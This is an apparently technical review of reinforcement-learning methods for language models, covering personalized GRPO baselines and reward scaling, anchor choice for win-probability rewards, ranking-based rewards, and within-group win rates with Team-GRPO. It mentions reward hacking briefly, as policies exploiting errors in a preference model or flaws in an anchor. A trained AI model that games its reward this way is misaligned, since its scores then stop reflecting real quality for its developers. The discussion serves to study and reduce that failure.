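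Real clusters did better than random ones, but it is unclear why cluster statistics should matter this much here. The published algorithm draws each group of responses for a single prompt and cluster, so GRPO's group mean doesn't mix clusters. The clusters' scales are also similar, because rewards are mostly binary, for right or wrong answers. A cluster with 65% accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.48, and one with 78% accuracy has 0.41.

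Noise could explain part of the gain. A single cluster and random labels should perform about equally, since both use nearly the same mean and standard deviation for every user, yet their accuracies differ by one percentage point. Elsewhere, the paper reports a smaller advantage on a four-candidate test, 65.8% against 63.8% for GRPO.

An example in the paper's appendix doesn't support the method either. In it, GRPO gives smaller average advantages to clusters with success rates of 10% or 90% (0.6) than to a cluster with a success rate of 50% (1.0). The paper claims that Personalized GRPO corrects this, but putting those clusters' means and standard deviations into the formula above gives the same advantages as GRPO.

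Three more tests rewarded generated text for its similarity to a reference text. Across two judge models and three judging prompts, Personalized GRPO beat GRPO 67% to 75% of the time on book reviews but only 50% to 56% of the time on song descriptions. The clusters for book reviews were star ratings that already appeared in the prompt, so they didn't represent different users. None of the tests used a reward model fitted to users' comparisons, the setting where arbitrary differences in scale are most likely.

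### Baseline mismatch and scale mismatch

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, analyze what goes wrong when GRPO uses a mean V and standard deviation σ pooled over users instead of the user's own. Their error has two parts:

(r − V_pool)/σ_pool − (r − V_u)/σ_u = (V_u − V_pool)/σ_pool + (r − V_u)(1/σ_pool − 1/σ_u).

The first term on the right is baseline mismatch and the second is scale mismatch. For the demanding user's better response, the pooled advantage is −0.67 instead of the correct +1, an error of −1.67. Baseline mismatch contributes −0.97 and scale mismatch −0.70. For the worse response, baseline mismatch is again −0.97, but scale mismatch is +0.70.

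Zhang and colleagues call both parts structural bias, but the two parts affect the policy differently. Baseline mismatch is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the expected gradient. Scale mismatch reduces the gap between the two responses' advantages from 2 to 0.6, which gives the demanding user's preferences less weight relative to the KL penalty.

Their method, PARPO, computes separate advantages for general quality and for personal preference and adds them with fixed weights. The quality part is ordinary GRPO. The personal part is

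Aᵢ = (rᵢ − max(r̄, m_u − γs_u)) / s_u,

where r̄ is the group mean, γ is a margin, and m_u and s_u are the user's mean and standard deviation, averaged over training with more weight on recent steps. According to the paper, the maximum keeps the baseline from rising too far above the user's past rewards. It actually keeps the baseline from falling too far below them.

That can bring back the original problem on hard prompts. Suppose m_u is 0.6, s_u is 0.1 and γ is 1, so the baseline can't fall below 0.5. If two responses to a hard prompt score 0.4 and 0.3, their advantages are −1 and −2, and training makes both less likely. With the group mean as the baseline, the advantages would be +0.5 and −0.5.

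Zhang and colleagues tested PARPO on ETAPP, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools such as calendars and shopping sites for 16 fictional users. A language model rated the results from 0 to 1. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the full system scored 0.771. Replacing PARPO with GRPO lowered the score to 0.723, and removing the user statistics while keeping the two separate rewards lowered it to 0.725. Nearly all of PARPO's gain over GRPO therefore depended on the user statistics.

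PARPO may improve on GRPO because it averages its standard deviation over many training steps, while GRPO estimates one from a handful of responses. The gain probably doesn't come from correcting a baseline pooled over users. For ETAPP-Hard, a harder version of the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues combined 200 tasks with the 16 users to make 3,200 prompts, each containing a user profile, so each GRPO group already belongs to a single user. Testing PARPO with one running standard deviation shared by all users would show whether the statistics need to be personal.

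The other ablations also make small differences hard to interpret. Removing the entire neural preference model lowered the score by only 0.010, but removing either of its two branches lowered it by about 0.05.

### Prompt difficulty and reward scale

If every response in a group is for the same prompt and user, the group mean accounts for both how demanding the user is and how difficult the prompt is. A running mean for the user doesn't account for the prompt's difficulty. Suppose a demanding user gives two responses to an easy prompt 0.5 and 0.4, and two responses to a hard prompt 0.1 and 0. With the user's overall mean of 0.25 as the baseline, training makes both responses to the easy prompt more likely and both responses to the hard one less likely.

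Wang and colleagues rewrite their advantage in a form that makes this clear (leaving out ε):

Aᵢ = (σ_G / σ_c) Âᵢ + (r̄ − μ_c) / σ_c,

where Âᵢ is the GRPO advantage and σ_G is the group's standard deviation. They describe the second term as a progress signal. But it is the same for every response in the group, so it only adds noise and the length effect described earlier. It also grows when rewards improve, because the running mean covers the whole of training. If a cluster's average reward rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6, the running mean at the end is 0.4, and most new responses have a positive advantage.

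The first term is more useful because it replaces the group's standard deviation with the cluster's, which avoids amplifying noise when a prompt's responses are nearly tied.

Using a non-personalized response as a baseline has the same limitation. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) subtracts both that response's reward and the group mean to teach the policy when personalization helps. If the non-personalized response scores 0.5 and two personalized ones score 0.8 and 0.6, both personalized responses get negative advantages even though they scored higher than the non-personalized one. The subtraction doesn't change the gap between them. For the policy to learn when to skip personalization, some responses in the group must skip it.

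Differences in scale remain a problem even when each group has one user. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of the learned user vector z gave rewards on vastly different scales. A larger reward gap may mean that a user chooses more consistently, rather than feels more strongly.

Under a KL penalty, the scale of a user's rewards affects how far the policy adapts to that user. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by 2.7 for the easily pleased user (a reward gap of 0.1) and by 7.4 for the demanding user (a gap of 0.2). Dividing each user's rewards by their standard deviation makes both gaps 2. With β reset to 1, the factor is then 7.4 for both users.

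Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation changes the balance between the rewards and the KL penalty during training. As the policy settles on responses a user likes, that user's rewards vary less, so the division gives them more weight relative to the penalty. Fixing the scale before training avoids this. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), which fits a separate reward model for each user, standardizes rewards over a pool before running PPO. Poddar and colleagues instead replace the raw reward with the probability that the user would prefer the response, which always lies between 0 and 1.

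Putting every user's rewards on the same scale isn't always fairer. A user's rewards may vary little because the user has no strong preference or because the reward model has learned little about that user, and scaling the rewards up then magnifies noise. If the policy doesn't receive the user context, rescaling also changes which users' preferences it learns to satisfy, just as changing the mix of users does.

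### A procedure for user-conditioned training

Each group should have one prompt and one user, with all K responses sampled using that user's context and scored with that user's reward. The baseline should be RLOO's leave-one-out baseline. If the policy doesn't receive the context, the same set of users should score every response, and their rewards should be averaged before computing the baseline, so that no response benefits from an easily pleased user. PPO doesn't use groups, so its critic needs the user context as an input.

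Each user's scale can be estimated before training by sampling several responses to each of a few dozen prompts from the reference policy and scoring this shared pool with every user's reward. A user's scale is the square root of the average variance of their rewards within each prompt. Differences between prompts are excluded because they can inflate the estimate. In the example with the easy and hard prompts, the overall standard deviation is 0.21, but the standard deviation within each prompt is only 0.05.

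Small differences in scale may not justify separate statistics for each user. In a 7-billion-parameter run with pass-or-fail rewards, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) found that the scaling factors of prompts with mixed results differed by at most a factor of 1.5, and the normalization schemes performed about the same. If users' scales differ by no more than that, one shared scale is a sensible default. If they differ more, the alternative is to divide the advantages by the user's scale after subtracting the group baseline. *ReCal* (2026), a method for training a model to route queries among language models, similarly standardizes advantages separately for each dataset.

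The shared pool also helps with users who rarely appear in training, because the reward model can score any number of responses for them. If a developer has to rely on rewards from training, one group of four gives a standard deviation with a relative error of about 41%, assuming normally distributed rewards. Twenty such groups reduce it to about 9%. Until then, it is safer to blend the user's variance v_u with the population's average variance v:

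s_u² = (n_u v_u + n₀ v) / (n_u + n₀).

Here n_u is the user's number of groups and n₀ sets the strength of the blending. With n₀ = 20, the estimate for a user with five groups comes 20% from their own rewards and 80% from the population. Zhu and colleagues similarly blend subgroup advantages with pooled ones. A minimum value for s_u prevents a nearly flat reward from producing huge advantages. These steps do not correct a reward model fitted to too few of the user's comparisons.

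Each user's raw reward should be logged during training, because advantages computed from running statistics can stay near zero while the policy improves or gets worse. It should be plotted as a gain over the reference policy on the same prompts, alongside the gain over a non-personalized response, which shows whether the context is helping. KL divergence and average response length should also be plotted for each user, since mismatched scales and baselines can affect both. The average absolute advantage shows whether a few users dominate the updates, and the share of groups with tied rewards shows which users provide little training signal. With thousands of users, plotting clusters and the worst-served 10% of users is more practical.

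## Choosing the anchor response for a win-probability reward

A win probability always lies between 0 and 1, so it avoids some of the problems with reward scales. The simplest way to train on one is to compare every sampled response y with an anchor, a fixed response y* to the same prompt. The reward is then

r(x, y) = P(y beats y* | x),

and training maximizes

E[P(y beats y* | x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

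With a fixed anchor response y*, maximizing the win-probability reward is the standard KL-regularized objective. Any two rewards differ by at most 1, so the optimal policy can multiply the reference policy's odds of one response over another by at most e^(1/β), which is about 150 at β = 0.2.

If the pairwise preference model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with a latent score s for each response, the reward for response y against anchor y* is σ(s(y) − s(y*)). The anchor therefore changes how far apart the rewards are but not their order.

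### How the anchor's strength affects the signal

Take two responses with latent scores of 1 and 2.

| Anchor's score | Win probability of the worse response | Win probability of the better response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The weak anchor loses to almost everything and the strong one beats almost everything, so neither distinguishes the two responses well.

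The problem is worse when the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts. If the policy produces the two responses equally often, it beats the weak anchor 96.7% of the time. About 76% of groups of eight then receive identical verdicts. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the gradient. With a 50% win rate, fewer than 1% of groups receive identical verdicts.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation would fix this if the judge returned exact probabilities, but it also amplifies the judge's errors. With exact probabilities, a group of these two responses would get advantages of +1 and −1 with any of the three anchors. If each win probability instead has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the better response almost always gets the higher reward with the anchor at 1.5, but only 66% of the time with the anchor at −2.

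With yes-or-no verdicts, division can't help a group whose verdicts are all the same, but it helps a little in the other groups. For groups with four responses of each quality, the average gap in advantage between better and worse responses is 0.52 with the anchor at 1.5 and 0.09 with the anchor at −2. Division reduces the ratio between these gaps from eight to about six.

A badly matched anchor makes useful verdicts rare but not less reliable. When exactly one of two responses scoring 2 and 1 beats the anchor, the odds that it is the better one are e^(2 − 1) to 1, a probability of 73%, whatever the anchor's score. Exactly one response beats the anchor 53% of the time when the anchor scores 1.5, and 6% of the time when it scores −2. Rescaling the reward doesn't produce more of these verdicts, so the developer needs a better anchor or more comparisons.

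### Evidence from benchmarks

The most direct study of anchor strength, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), concerns evaluation rather than training. It used each of 22 language models in turn as the anchor for ranking the others on 750 prompts, then compared the results with a ranking based on every pair of models. Anchors from the middle of the ranking generally gave the closest match, and the strongest and weakest models gave the worst.

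A prompt is informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. With OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, as the anchor, only 45% of comparisons were informative, because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. The best anchor by this measure, o3 Mini, reached 61%. The rank correlation with the all-pairs ranking was 0.82 for o3 and 0.96 for Gemma 3 27B, the best anchor by that measure. Choosing a poor anchor did about as much damage as choosing a poor judge.

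Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that "mediocre" is relative to the models being compared, so a stronger set of models needs a stronger anchor. In training, all the responses come from the current policy, which suggests using an anchor about as good as the policy's typical response. This evidence is indirect because a benchmark ranks different models by averaging over hundreds of prompts, while training has to distinguish between one model's responses to a single prompt.

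A small pilot can identify bad anchors. With ten prompts and at least three models, the estimated share of informative comparisons correlated above 0.86 with the share on the full benchmark. Before training, a developer could similarly sample a group of responses to each of a few dozen prompts and count how many groups get mixed verdicts.

### Where the anchor comes from

| Anchor | Does the reward's meaning drift? | Strength relative to the policy |
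|---|---|---|
| Human or stronger-model answer | No | Often too strong at first |
| Current policy's greedy answer | Yes, with every update | Stays close |
| Sample from a frozen reference policy | No | Close at first, then too weak |
| Several fixed answers of different strengths | No | At least one stays close for longer |

An answer written by a person or a stronger model gives the policy a lot of room to improve, but an untrained policy may lose nearly every comparison. The answer may also differ in style from the policy's responses, which can make the preference model less accurate. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo et al., 2025) took its anchors from the model at the start of reinforcement learning, partly for this reason and partly because human answers are too expensive to collect for a large set of prompts.

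The current policy's greedy answer is the one it produces by always picking the most probable next token. This anchor keeps up with the policy, but the reward for any given response changes as the anchor does. A response that scores 2 has a 73% chance of beating a greedy answer that scores 1. Once the greedy answer has improved to 3, the same response has only a 27% chance of winning.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, argue that this drift makes training unstable. Their proof assumes that the anchors are samples from the current policy, and it adds a term to the gradient for the policy's effect on its own anchors. But training code normally treats the anchor as fixed when computing the gradient, which leaves this term out of the update. The reward still changes between updates, but all responses in a group are compared with the same anchor, so the group baseline removes any change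 that affects them equally. The gaps between responses can still change, and so can their order if the preferences aren't transitive. Drift is a bigger problem for PPO, because the critic's predictions go out of date. Drift also makes progress harder to see, since the policy's win rate against its own greedy answer can stay near 50% while both improve.

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to plan trips and tested the current policy's greedy answer as an anchor. With this anchor, the model's average win rate against plans from strong commercial models rose from 16.4% after supervised fine-tuning to 27.8%. Comparing all pairs of responses within each group of eight gave 32.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to the anchor comparison, which measures each response's margin over the anchor but can miss small differences between responses.

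Using a sample from a frozen reference policy as the anchor keeps the reward's meaning fixed. The anchor is well matched at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are the same model. If the policy's typical score then rises by 3, the policy wins 95% of comparisons and the training signal weakens.

Using several anchors of different strengths reduces this problem. Suppose the reward is the average win probability against anchors with scores of −2, 1.5 and 5. The rewards for responses with scores of 1 and 2 then differ by 0.10, compared with 0.24 using only the anchor at 1.5. But after the policy has improved and its responses have scores of 4 and 5, their rewards still differ by 0.09, compared with 0.05 using the single anchor. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses a weak, a medium and a strong anchor in this way to evaluate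 models. Several anchors also make it harder for the policy to win by exploiting a flaw in one of them.

### Correcting for the order of the responses

Judges often favor a response because of its position in the prompt. If this bias adds 1 to the latent score of whichever response comes first, the first of two equally good responses wins 73% of the time.

Xu and colleagues ask their preference model about both orders and average the answers:

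r(x, y) = ½ [P(y wins | y comes first) + P(y wins | y* comes first)].

When the two orders are averaged, a response identical to the anchor gets exactly 0.5. The correction is imperfect for unequal responses. With a true gap of 1, the two orders give 0.88 and 0.50, which average to 0.69 instead of 0.73.

They also reduced the preference model's bias during training by putting both orders of each pair in the same batch and penalizing inconsistent answers. On test data similar to the training data, the model was 68.3% accurate in one order and 68.4% in the other, and averaging its predictions over both orders raised accuracy to 69.5%. On less familiar data, averaging gave 74.4%, which did not improve on the more accurate order.

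Zhang and colleagues also score each pair in both orders. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* does the same and counts a tie as half a win, so the score against each anchor is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Wang and colleagues make only one call and pick the order at random. This removes the bias on average but adds noise within a group. With the bias above, two responses exactly as good as the anchor could get win probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 just because one came first and the other second. If a developer can run only one order, it is safer to put the anchor in the same position for the whole group. Then, if the bias adds the same amount to every comparison, it acts like a change in the anchor's strength and doesn't change how the responses rank.

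### Pairwise-RL and saturation as a weight

Pairwise-RL, a method from Xu and colleagues at ByteDance, trains a language model on 261,760 human comparisons to judge whether one response is better than another. It then runs PPO, using as the reward the probability that a response beats a single anchor response for the same prompt.

They regard saturation as partly useful. Raising a response's score from 0 to 1 above the anchor's increases its win probability by 0.23, but raising it from 4 to 5 above adds only 0.01. The policy gains little from improving on prompts where it already wins easily, so training concentrates on prompts where the policy and the anchor are closely matched. Xu and colleagues argue that this reduces reward hacking because it weakens the incentive to reach very high scores that the preference model may have got wrong.

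The same weighting applies to prompts where the policy loses badly, which may be the ones where it most needs to improve. Dividing by each group's standard deviation would also cancel much of this weighting. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues show that shrinking large advantages lowers an upper bound on how far one update can move the policy. A smaller learning rate lowers the same bound.

### What the critic should see

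When the reward is a win probability, PPO's critic has to predict a reward that depends on the anchor. Xu and colleagues describe a dilemma over whether to include the anchor in the critic's input. If it is included, the critic evaluates a state that the policy never has, since the policy must respond without the anchor, but if it is left out, the critic lacks information it needs to predict the reward.

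They tried both designs. The first simply puts the anchor in the critic's input. The second hides the anchor and trains the critic on a different target. A scalar reward model r_p learns to imitate the pairwise model by minimizing

(P(y beats y*) − (r_p(y) − r_p(y*)))²,

and its scores then train the critic. The policy's advantages still use the original win probability.

| Critic | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Knowledge | Language | Instructions |
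|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the anchor | 39.5 | 36.4 | 18.9 | 58.6 | 59.5 | 38.0 |
| Doesn't see it | 36.8 | 34.0 | 15.8 | 55.7 | 57.2 | 38.4 |

The critic that was given the anchor did better in five of six categories. Xu and colleagues attribute the other critic's results to the imitation step, because a scalar model has to score each response separately. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the anchor. That would require training a critic directly on the win probability without giving it the anchor.

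Because the anchor doesn't depend on the sampled response, an accurate critic can use it to predict the policy's average reward without biasing the gradient, which weakens the objection to showing the critic the anchor. RLOO and GRPO avoid this choice if every response in a group is compared with the same anchor, because the group mean then already reflects the anchor's strength.

### Results with a 70-billion-parameter model

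In the full comparison, Xu and colleagues trained an in-house 70-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO and with Pairwise-RL, using the critic that takes the anchor as input. The overall score on ByteDance's internal tests was 50.9 with PPO and 52.3 with Pairwise-RL. Six of the seven categories improved, and the seventh, science and engineering, fell from 59.2 to 58.8.

Among the public benchmarks, scores rose most on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test (50.2 to 54.2); GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (52.1 to 55.1); and IFEval, which tests instruction following (84.3 to 86.7). Scores on three others rose by less than a point. The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench fell from 47.4 to 45.9, and the reasoning benchmark BBH fell from 90.5 to 90.0.

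Xu and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains mainly to less reward hacking, but they don't report how the reward and an independent measure of quality changed during training. Their comparison also changes both the reward model and the objective, so some of the improvement might come simply from the pairwise model being more accurate than the scalar one (69.5% against 65.8% on the familiar test data). Running PPO on σ(r(y) − r(y*)) with the scalar model would show how much the anchor alone contributes.

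### Anchors should be good and consistent

To create an anchor, Xu and colleagues sampled n responses from the fine-tuned model and kept the one that a scalar reward model scored highest. They varied n in runs with a smaller model.

| Anchor | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| One random response | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
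| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

An anchor somewhat better than the starting policy makes sense, because the policy can approach it and then overtake it. If training raises the policy's typical score from 0 to 3, the slope of the win probability stays at about 0.15 or higher with an anchor that scores 1.5, but falls to about 0.05 by the end of training with an anchor that scores 0.

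Xu and colleagues attribute the decline after n = 30 to errors in the scalar reward model. With more candidates, the top-scoring response is more likely to be one that the model overrates. Saturation could have a similar effect, since even with a perfect selector, a new sample would have only a 1 in 51 chance of beating the best of 50. The team also measured anchor quality with the pairwise model and report that final performance fell with it, which fits their explanation better than saturation does. However, the differences after n = 30 are half a point or less, so it is uncertain where the peak lies.

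More surprisingly, the worst of five responses made a better anchor than one random response. Xu and colleagues attribute this to consistency, since the quality of a single response varies a lot between prompts. An average win rate can hide this variation. If a policy wins 97% of the time on half the prompts and 3% on the other half, its average is 50%, but most groups of eight still get identical yes-or-no verdicts. The pattern varied by skill, and the random anchor gave the highest coding score.

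### Counting wins instead of using probabilities

Judges are often more accurate when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. But the reasoning usually settles the answer before the verdict, so the verdict's probability is close to 0 or 1 and contains little more information than a yes or no. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in a judge that rated one response at a time, with 88% of its probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9.

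Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) uses only the verdicts, and a response's reward is 0.1 times its number of wins. One version compares the responses in a group with each other, and the other compares each response with n anchors from a frozen reference policy.

Using several verdicts per response makes it much less likely that every response in a group gets the same reward. With a 96.7% win rate and one anchor, all the rewards are identical in about 76% of groups of eight responses. With eight anchors and independent verdicts, all 64 comparisons are wins in only about 12% of groups.

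Both versions can query the judge several times about each pair and take a majority vote. Comparisons within the group can still form cycles. Suppose A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. Each response has one win, so all three get the same reward. RRC repairs the cycle by accepting verdicts in order of margin, largest first, and rejecting any that contradict those already accepted. It accepts A over B and B over C, then rejects C over A. The final order is A, B, C, with two, one and zero wins.

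This is a fast approximation to the Kemeny rule, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest votes. In the example, it finds the Kemeny order, which contradicts 8 votes, while the next best order contradicts 10. Removing the repair step lowered scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. The repair treats cycles as errors by the judge, so it would impose a false order if the preferences really were cyclic.

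### Results for ranking-based rewards

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and eight anchors. The table shows results for 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before answering. The AlpacaEval 2 score is the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 responses.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
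|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Token probability against the current greedy answer | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins within the group, eight votes and cycle repair | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Wins against frozen anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins against frozen anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

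The policy scored 27.4 on AlpacaEval 2 before reinforcement learning, and DPO raised this to 29.8. Counting wins also beat the token probability with a Qwen2.5 policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge. In that setup, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 30.9 with the token probability, 33.2 with wins within the group and 34.5 with frozen anchors.

Extra judging alone doesn't explain the gains. Using the 3-billion-parameter judge, Wang and colleagues gave the greedy-answer method as many judge calls as RRC. It scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with majority votes and 30.1 with averaged probabilities. Counting wins within the group scored 36.4, and using frozen anchors scored 35.8.

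This comparison doesn't show that anchors should be frozen. The greedy-answer method uses one anchor from the current policy, while RRC uses eight from a frozen policy, so the gain could come from having more anchors. Testing eight anchors sampled from the current policy would separate the effect of freezing from the effect of using more anchors. Frozen anchors also had only a small advantage over comparisons within the group, and required more judge calls at these settings (64 per prompt, against 28).

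Additional votes and anchors helped less and less. With frozen anchors, eight votes lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.2 to 34.8 for a policy that didn't reason before answering. Eight or 16 anchors provided much of the benefit, and performance leveled off or fell slightly at 256. Wang and colleagues suspect that such a large set contains many similar anchors. Redundancy explains why the gains stop. It doesn't explain the small decline, because extra independent samples from the same reference policy only make the estimated win rate more precise, so the decline may just be noise.

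### Replacing an anchor during training

Wang and colleagues selected the checkpoint that scored best on validation prompts, so their results don't show what happens once a policy is clearly better than its frozen anchors. With one anchor, yes-or-no verdicts and groups of eight, about 17% of groups are uninformative at an 80% win rate and 43% at a 90% win rate. A developer can track this share for each prompt and, when it gets too high, replace the anchor with, for example, a response from a recent checkpoint.

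Replacing anchors occasionally keeps the reward fixed between replacements, which makes it easier for a critic to learn than if the anchor changed with every update. However, win rates from before and after a replacement aren't comparable, because a policy that wins 50% of the time against the new anchor may be better than one that won 90% against the old one. The developer should therefore keep scoring some responses against the original anchors, ideally a set of different strengths so that these scores don't saturate too.

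## Scoring sampled responses by comparing them with each other

The other responses in a group can serve as anchors too. Training has to sample them anyway, and because they come from the current policy, they stay about as good as the response under comparison, however much the policy improves. For a group of K responses to prompt x, the within-group win rate of response i is

rᵢ = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ P(yᵢ beats yⱼ | x),

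where the sum runs over the other K − 1 responses. RRC's within-group win counts are the same reward on a different scale, with verdicts in place of probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues compared responses within a group because a judge that scores responses one at a time does not distinguish well between similar ones. As their policy improved, the scores in a group bunched together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. When they scored the same responses repeatedly, the noise was about as large as the differences between responses.

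### A reward whose average cannot rise

Each pair of responses contributes P(yᵢ beats yⱼ) + P(yⱼ beats yᵢ) = 1 to the sum of wins, and a group of K responses has K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Each response's reward is its sum of wins divided by K − 1, so the rewards in a group always add up to K/2 and average ½, regardless of how good the responses are.

Training still works because each update treats a response's opponents as fixed. Let p(y) be the probability that response y beats a fresh sample from the current policy, which is also y's expected win rate within a group. The update E[p(y) ∇log π(y)] is the gradient of the policy's win probability against a frozen copy of itself. That probability is ½ before the update, but its gradient usually isn't zero, so the update makes the policy more likely to beat the copy. If the gradient also passed through the copy, the two contributions would cancel, because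 any change that helped the policy win would help the copy equally.

Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often, and the first beats the second 80% of the time. The first has an expected reward of 0.65 and the second 0.35, so training favors the first. Once the policy produces the first response 90% of the time, the expected rewards fall to 0.53 and 0.23. The policy has improved, but its average reward is still 0.5. As with a greedy anchor, the reward curve doesn't show progress.

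### A group with a three-way cycle

In the group below, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. D usually loses to all three. Each entry is the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | A | B | C | D | Win rate | Advantage | Advantage divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | +0.20 | +1.07 |
| B | 0.1 | – | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
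| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | – | 0.7 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.53 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | 0.20 | −0.30 | −1.60 |

The win rates of four responses always add up to 2, and each response's advantage is its win rate minus ½. RLOO's advantages are 4/3 as large (+0.27, 0, +0.13 and −0.40).

No scalar reward can reproduce the cycle, but the responses can still be ranked by win rate. A comes first even though C beats it 70% of the time, because A does much better than C against B and D. Ranking by win rate is again the Borda count, with the group as the pool, so removing one response can reverse the order of two others. Without B, C's win rate would be 0.70 and A's 0.60.

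With cyclic preferences, the order also changes with what the policy currently produces. Suppose training removes D, and the policy now produces A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. A then beats a fresh sample 48% of the time and C does so 61% of the time, so the next update favors C.

If the judge returned only the majority verdict for each pair, A, B and C would have two wins each and get an advantage of +0.17, while D would get −0.50. The policy would learn to avoid D, but not which of the other three to prefer.

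### How GRPO counts a response's effect on its groupmates

Win rates depend on the group, so the identity that Gao and colleagues derived for GRPO's update applies to them. It uses two quantities:

own(y) = the expected reward of a response y,

ext(y) = the expected total reward of its K − 1 groupmates, given that y is in the group.

Up to a positive factor, the expected update is

E[(own(y) + α ext(y)) ∇log π(y)].

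α depends on the baseline. It is −1/(K − 1) for RLOO and for GRPO without division by the standard deviation, and 0 if the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response at all. The gradient of the group's average reward has α = 1.

For win rates, the groupmates share whatever the response doesn't win, so ext(y) = K/2 − own(y). Substituting this gives

own(y) + α ext(y) = (1 − α) own(y) + αK/2.

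The last term is constant, so it contributes nothing to the expected gradient. With GRPO's α, the remaining weight is K/(K − 1), which is 2 for groups of two and 1.14 for groups of eight. GRPO therefore changes the size of the signal but not its direction. GRPO also encourages a response to lower its groupmates' rewards, which is harmless here because a response does that by beating them.

When the win rate is the only reward, even the change in size disappears. The group mean is always ½, so GRPO subtracts a constant, and the factor K/(K − 1) cancels the (K − 1)/K by which GRPO shrinks advantages. The factor matters when a developer adds the win rate to an ordinary reward, such as one for correct formatting. The win rate's effective weight is then K/(K − 1) times the weight the developer chose.

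With α = 1, the weight is zero. Gao and colleagues propose an estimator with this α, called Team-GRPO, for rewards that should improve the group as a whole. Its advantage for response k is

Aₖ = R(group) − K/(K − 1) · R(group without yₖ),

where R is the total reward of a set of responses, recomputed as if that set were the whole group. For win rates and K of at least 3, the first total is K/2 and the second is (K − 1)/2. The advantage is then exactly zero for every response in every group, and the policy learns nothing from the comparisons.

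Gao and colleagues note that GRPO amplifies within-group win rates and that this is harmless when there is no other reward. They support this with a proof and exact calculations on small sets of answers. Their language model experiments tested diversity and how closely outputs matched a target distribution, not win rates.

### A diversity bonus needs the opposite treatment

A bonus for being different from another response has the same value for both members of the pair, so a response that earns it raises its groupmates' rewards as much as its own. The bonus's weight in the update is therefore 1 + α instead of 1 − α. This weight is 2 in the true gradient and (K − 2)/(K − 1) in GRPO. GRPO therefore gives the bonus none of its true-gradient weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight.

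This explains why GRPO with two samples did so badly on the opinion questions, which come from GlobalOpinionQA, a multi-country survey dataset. The policy answered as a random adult from a given country. Each sample's reward was twice the share of people in that country who chose the same answer, minus the share of the other samples in its group that gave that answer. With two samples, the penalty cancels and only popularity is left, so the best policy always gives the most common answer. After GRPO training, at least 90% of the policy's samples gave the same answer on 97% of test questions.

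Team-GRPO lowered the squared error from 0.20 to 0.08, while GRPO raised it to 0.49 with the same number of samples. Larger groups reduced GRPO's error, but only to 0.18 for groups of both four and eight.

A developer who wants to reward both win rate and diversity should compute the advantages separately, using rᵢ − ½ for the win rate and Team-GRPO for the diversity bonus, and then add them. This works because advantages are linear in the reward when they aren't divided by the standard deviation. If the developer applied one estimator to the summed reward instead, GRPO would weaken the diversity bonus, and Team-GRPO would cancel the win-rate reward.

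### Self-play with a single policy

Rewarding a policy for beating its own samples predates these group methods. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) called their version Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They start from a game in which two policies each try to produce the preferred response. Earlier methods trained two policies against each other, which takes more memory and can be unstable.

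SPO needs only one policy because the game is symmetric. If both players start from the same policy and use the same learning algorithm, they make the same update in every round and remain identical. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium if the algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is the gap between the algorithm's total loss and that of the best fixed policy in hindsight.

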